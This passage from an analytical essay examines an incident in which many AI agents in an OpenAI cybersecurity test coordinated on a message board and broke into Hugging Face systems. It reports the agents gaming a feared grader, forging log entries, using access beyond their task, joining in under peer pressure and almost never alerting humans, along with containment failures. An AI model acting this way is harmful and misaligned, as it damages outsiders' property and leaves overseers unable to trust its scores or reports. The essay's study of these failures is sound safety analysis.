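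Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and records. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full abilities.

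#### What the agents wanted

Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to break into a program by using one particular flaw. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents also became more likely to join the discussion the longer OpenAI let them work.

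The agents soon found a way to work out the answers without using the required flaw. But they believed a grader would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained that way. They therefore set out to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but did not have time to check the classifications in detail. The model classified 97 agents as interested in the grader, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. It labeled the grader as the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions.

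The difference matters because copying an answer is ordinary cheating, while studying a grader to deceive it is closer to what Dung fears, a system that learns to win people's approval by deceiving them. However, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about fooling automatic checks but very rarely about fooling people.

OpenAI's scoring did not include the grader the agents feared, one that would read the records, so they could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they already had. If they had known this, they would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face. But they would still have cheated, and OpenAI might have mistaken their scores for a true measure of ability.

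#### Values, training and containment

OpenAI gave the agents the test, so the goal of passing it was not an alien value. The agents lacked enough concern for other people's property to outweigh that goal. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This fits Yudkowsky's picture of an AI that harms people without hating them, although the harm was far smaller than any he has in mind.

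Many of the agents noticed that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another held back from shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the access it had gained. A third asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset and gave up the idea when another agent objected. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack joined in. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

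OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to training. In one earlier task, a model had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and was rewarded. OpenAI's review found that cheating and attempts to access systems outside the task both became more common during the training that produced the research model. Kutasov and colleagues had concluded that rewards did not cause Claude's blackmail, but rewards appear to have encouraged the behaviour here. Two models can therefore both care too little about other people for different reasons, and they may need different remedies.

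Containment failed too, after several warnings. In May, OpenAI's agents used a shared service to leave one another messages, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents in an ExploitGym test, but they saw no need to stop the test. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken control of the shared service. OpenAI closed some of the gaps, and cybersecurity tests resumed two days later. The managers in charge of incident response did not yet know how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI did not notice the new activity until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

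The agents' instructions and surrounding software also made a difference. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI gave a model the instructions and software that it uses in a product for customers. The model's tendency to break into systems outside its task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI changed both together, so the result does not show which mattered more. But it does suggest that, in some settings, these models will not use every available means to get a high score.

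The attack therefore had all three causes. Removing any one of them might have prevented it, but each remedy would have left a different danger. Stopping the tests on 27 June would have been easiest, but the models would still have been willing to cheat elsewhere. Models that cared more about outsiders would not have attacked Hugging Face, but criminals could still have used the same security flaws. Competition with other developers gives a company a reason to restart its tests quickly, but neither report shows that it caused OpenAI's lapses.

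#### How the agents treated one another

Many agents spent time on work that could not improve their own scores. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task because the results might help others. One agent with most of its working time left hesitated to give that time up, but agreed after others urged it to. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents taking advantage of the others' work without contributing.

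Such sacrifices do not require much concern for others. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that an experiment would end this chance but raise the chances of 500 other agents by one percentage point each. Together, the others can then expect five more passes. The agent should go ahead if it values another agent's pass at more than 0.4% of its own. Many of the volunteers already thought they had spoiled their chances, so they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments decided not to run its own version because the risk to its task seemed too great.

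The cooperation may come from training. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks they carried the habit over to situations where they had no such tool. About 95% of the agents were copies of the same model. Hendrycks calls AIs selfish if they help their own kind at others' expense, so these agents could count as selfish by his definition even when they made sacrifices for one another.

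Cooperation also makes a rare tendency more dangerous. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1% chance of starting an attack that the others will join. One of them will almost certainly start it. If better training cuts each agent's chance to 0.01%, the chance of an attack is still 11%. If the agents cannot communicate, one agent's bad decision does not spread to the others. At Hugging Face, participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one of them showed that a method worked.

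Within a few days, the agents had developed rules for sharing work, vetoing risky plans and proving who had sent a message. They did not always follow these rules, but the rules resemble the institutions that Hanson expects AIs to build because they need them. The rules also support his critics' fear that AIs could build institutions that don't include people. Wijk and colleagues found at most six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent tried to. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead.

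OpenAI was partly responsible for this because it had put the agents in an environment with no human user. One agent noted that there was nobody to notify. A clear way to report problems would be easy to add and would fit Hanson's advice to let people and AIs share institutions. But no agent looked for a way to reach people, so they might not have used a reporting channel.

### How far the evidence reaches

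None of these systems had a decisive advantage. Many of the attackers stopped early on 12 July, probably because some outside process shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some of those that lost access decided to wait. The attack therefore shows how AIs behave when people can still stop them. It gives only indirect evidence about how they would behave when nobody can stop them, which is the case that worries Chalmers most.

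Investigators also have to infer an AI's goals from what it does and writes, and the agents' written reasoning may not accurately explain why they acted. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false entries the agents had made while testing ways to fool the grader. These entries were small and easy to spot, but more careful ones might have gone unnoticed. Wijk and colleagues had too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

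Much of the evidence about causes comes from the developers. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, could not run the main research model, and did not investigate how training had produced its behaviour. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the claim that rewards encouraged the cheating. Similarly, the claim that rewards did not cause Claude's blackmail comes from Anthropic's researchers. OpenAI checked the investigators' report for confidential information before allowing them to publish it. They say that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions.

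OpenAI calls the attack an outlier that required a rare combination of events. But Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading developers' agents acted against their users' wishes, escaped from tests or made up results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. These experts could then repeat an incident with solvable tasks, different instructions or a differently trained model, and see which change prevents it.
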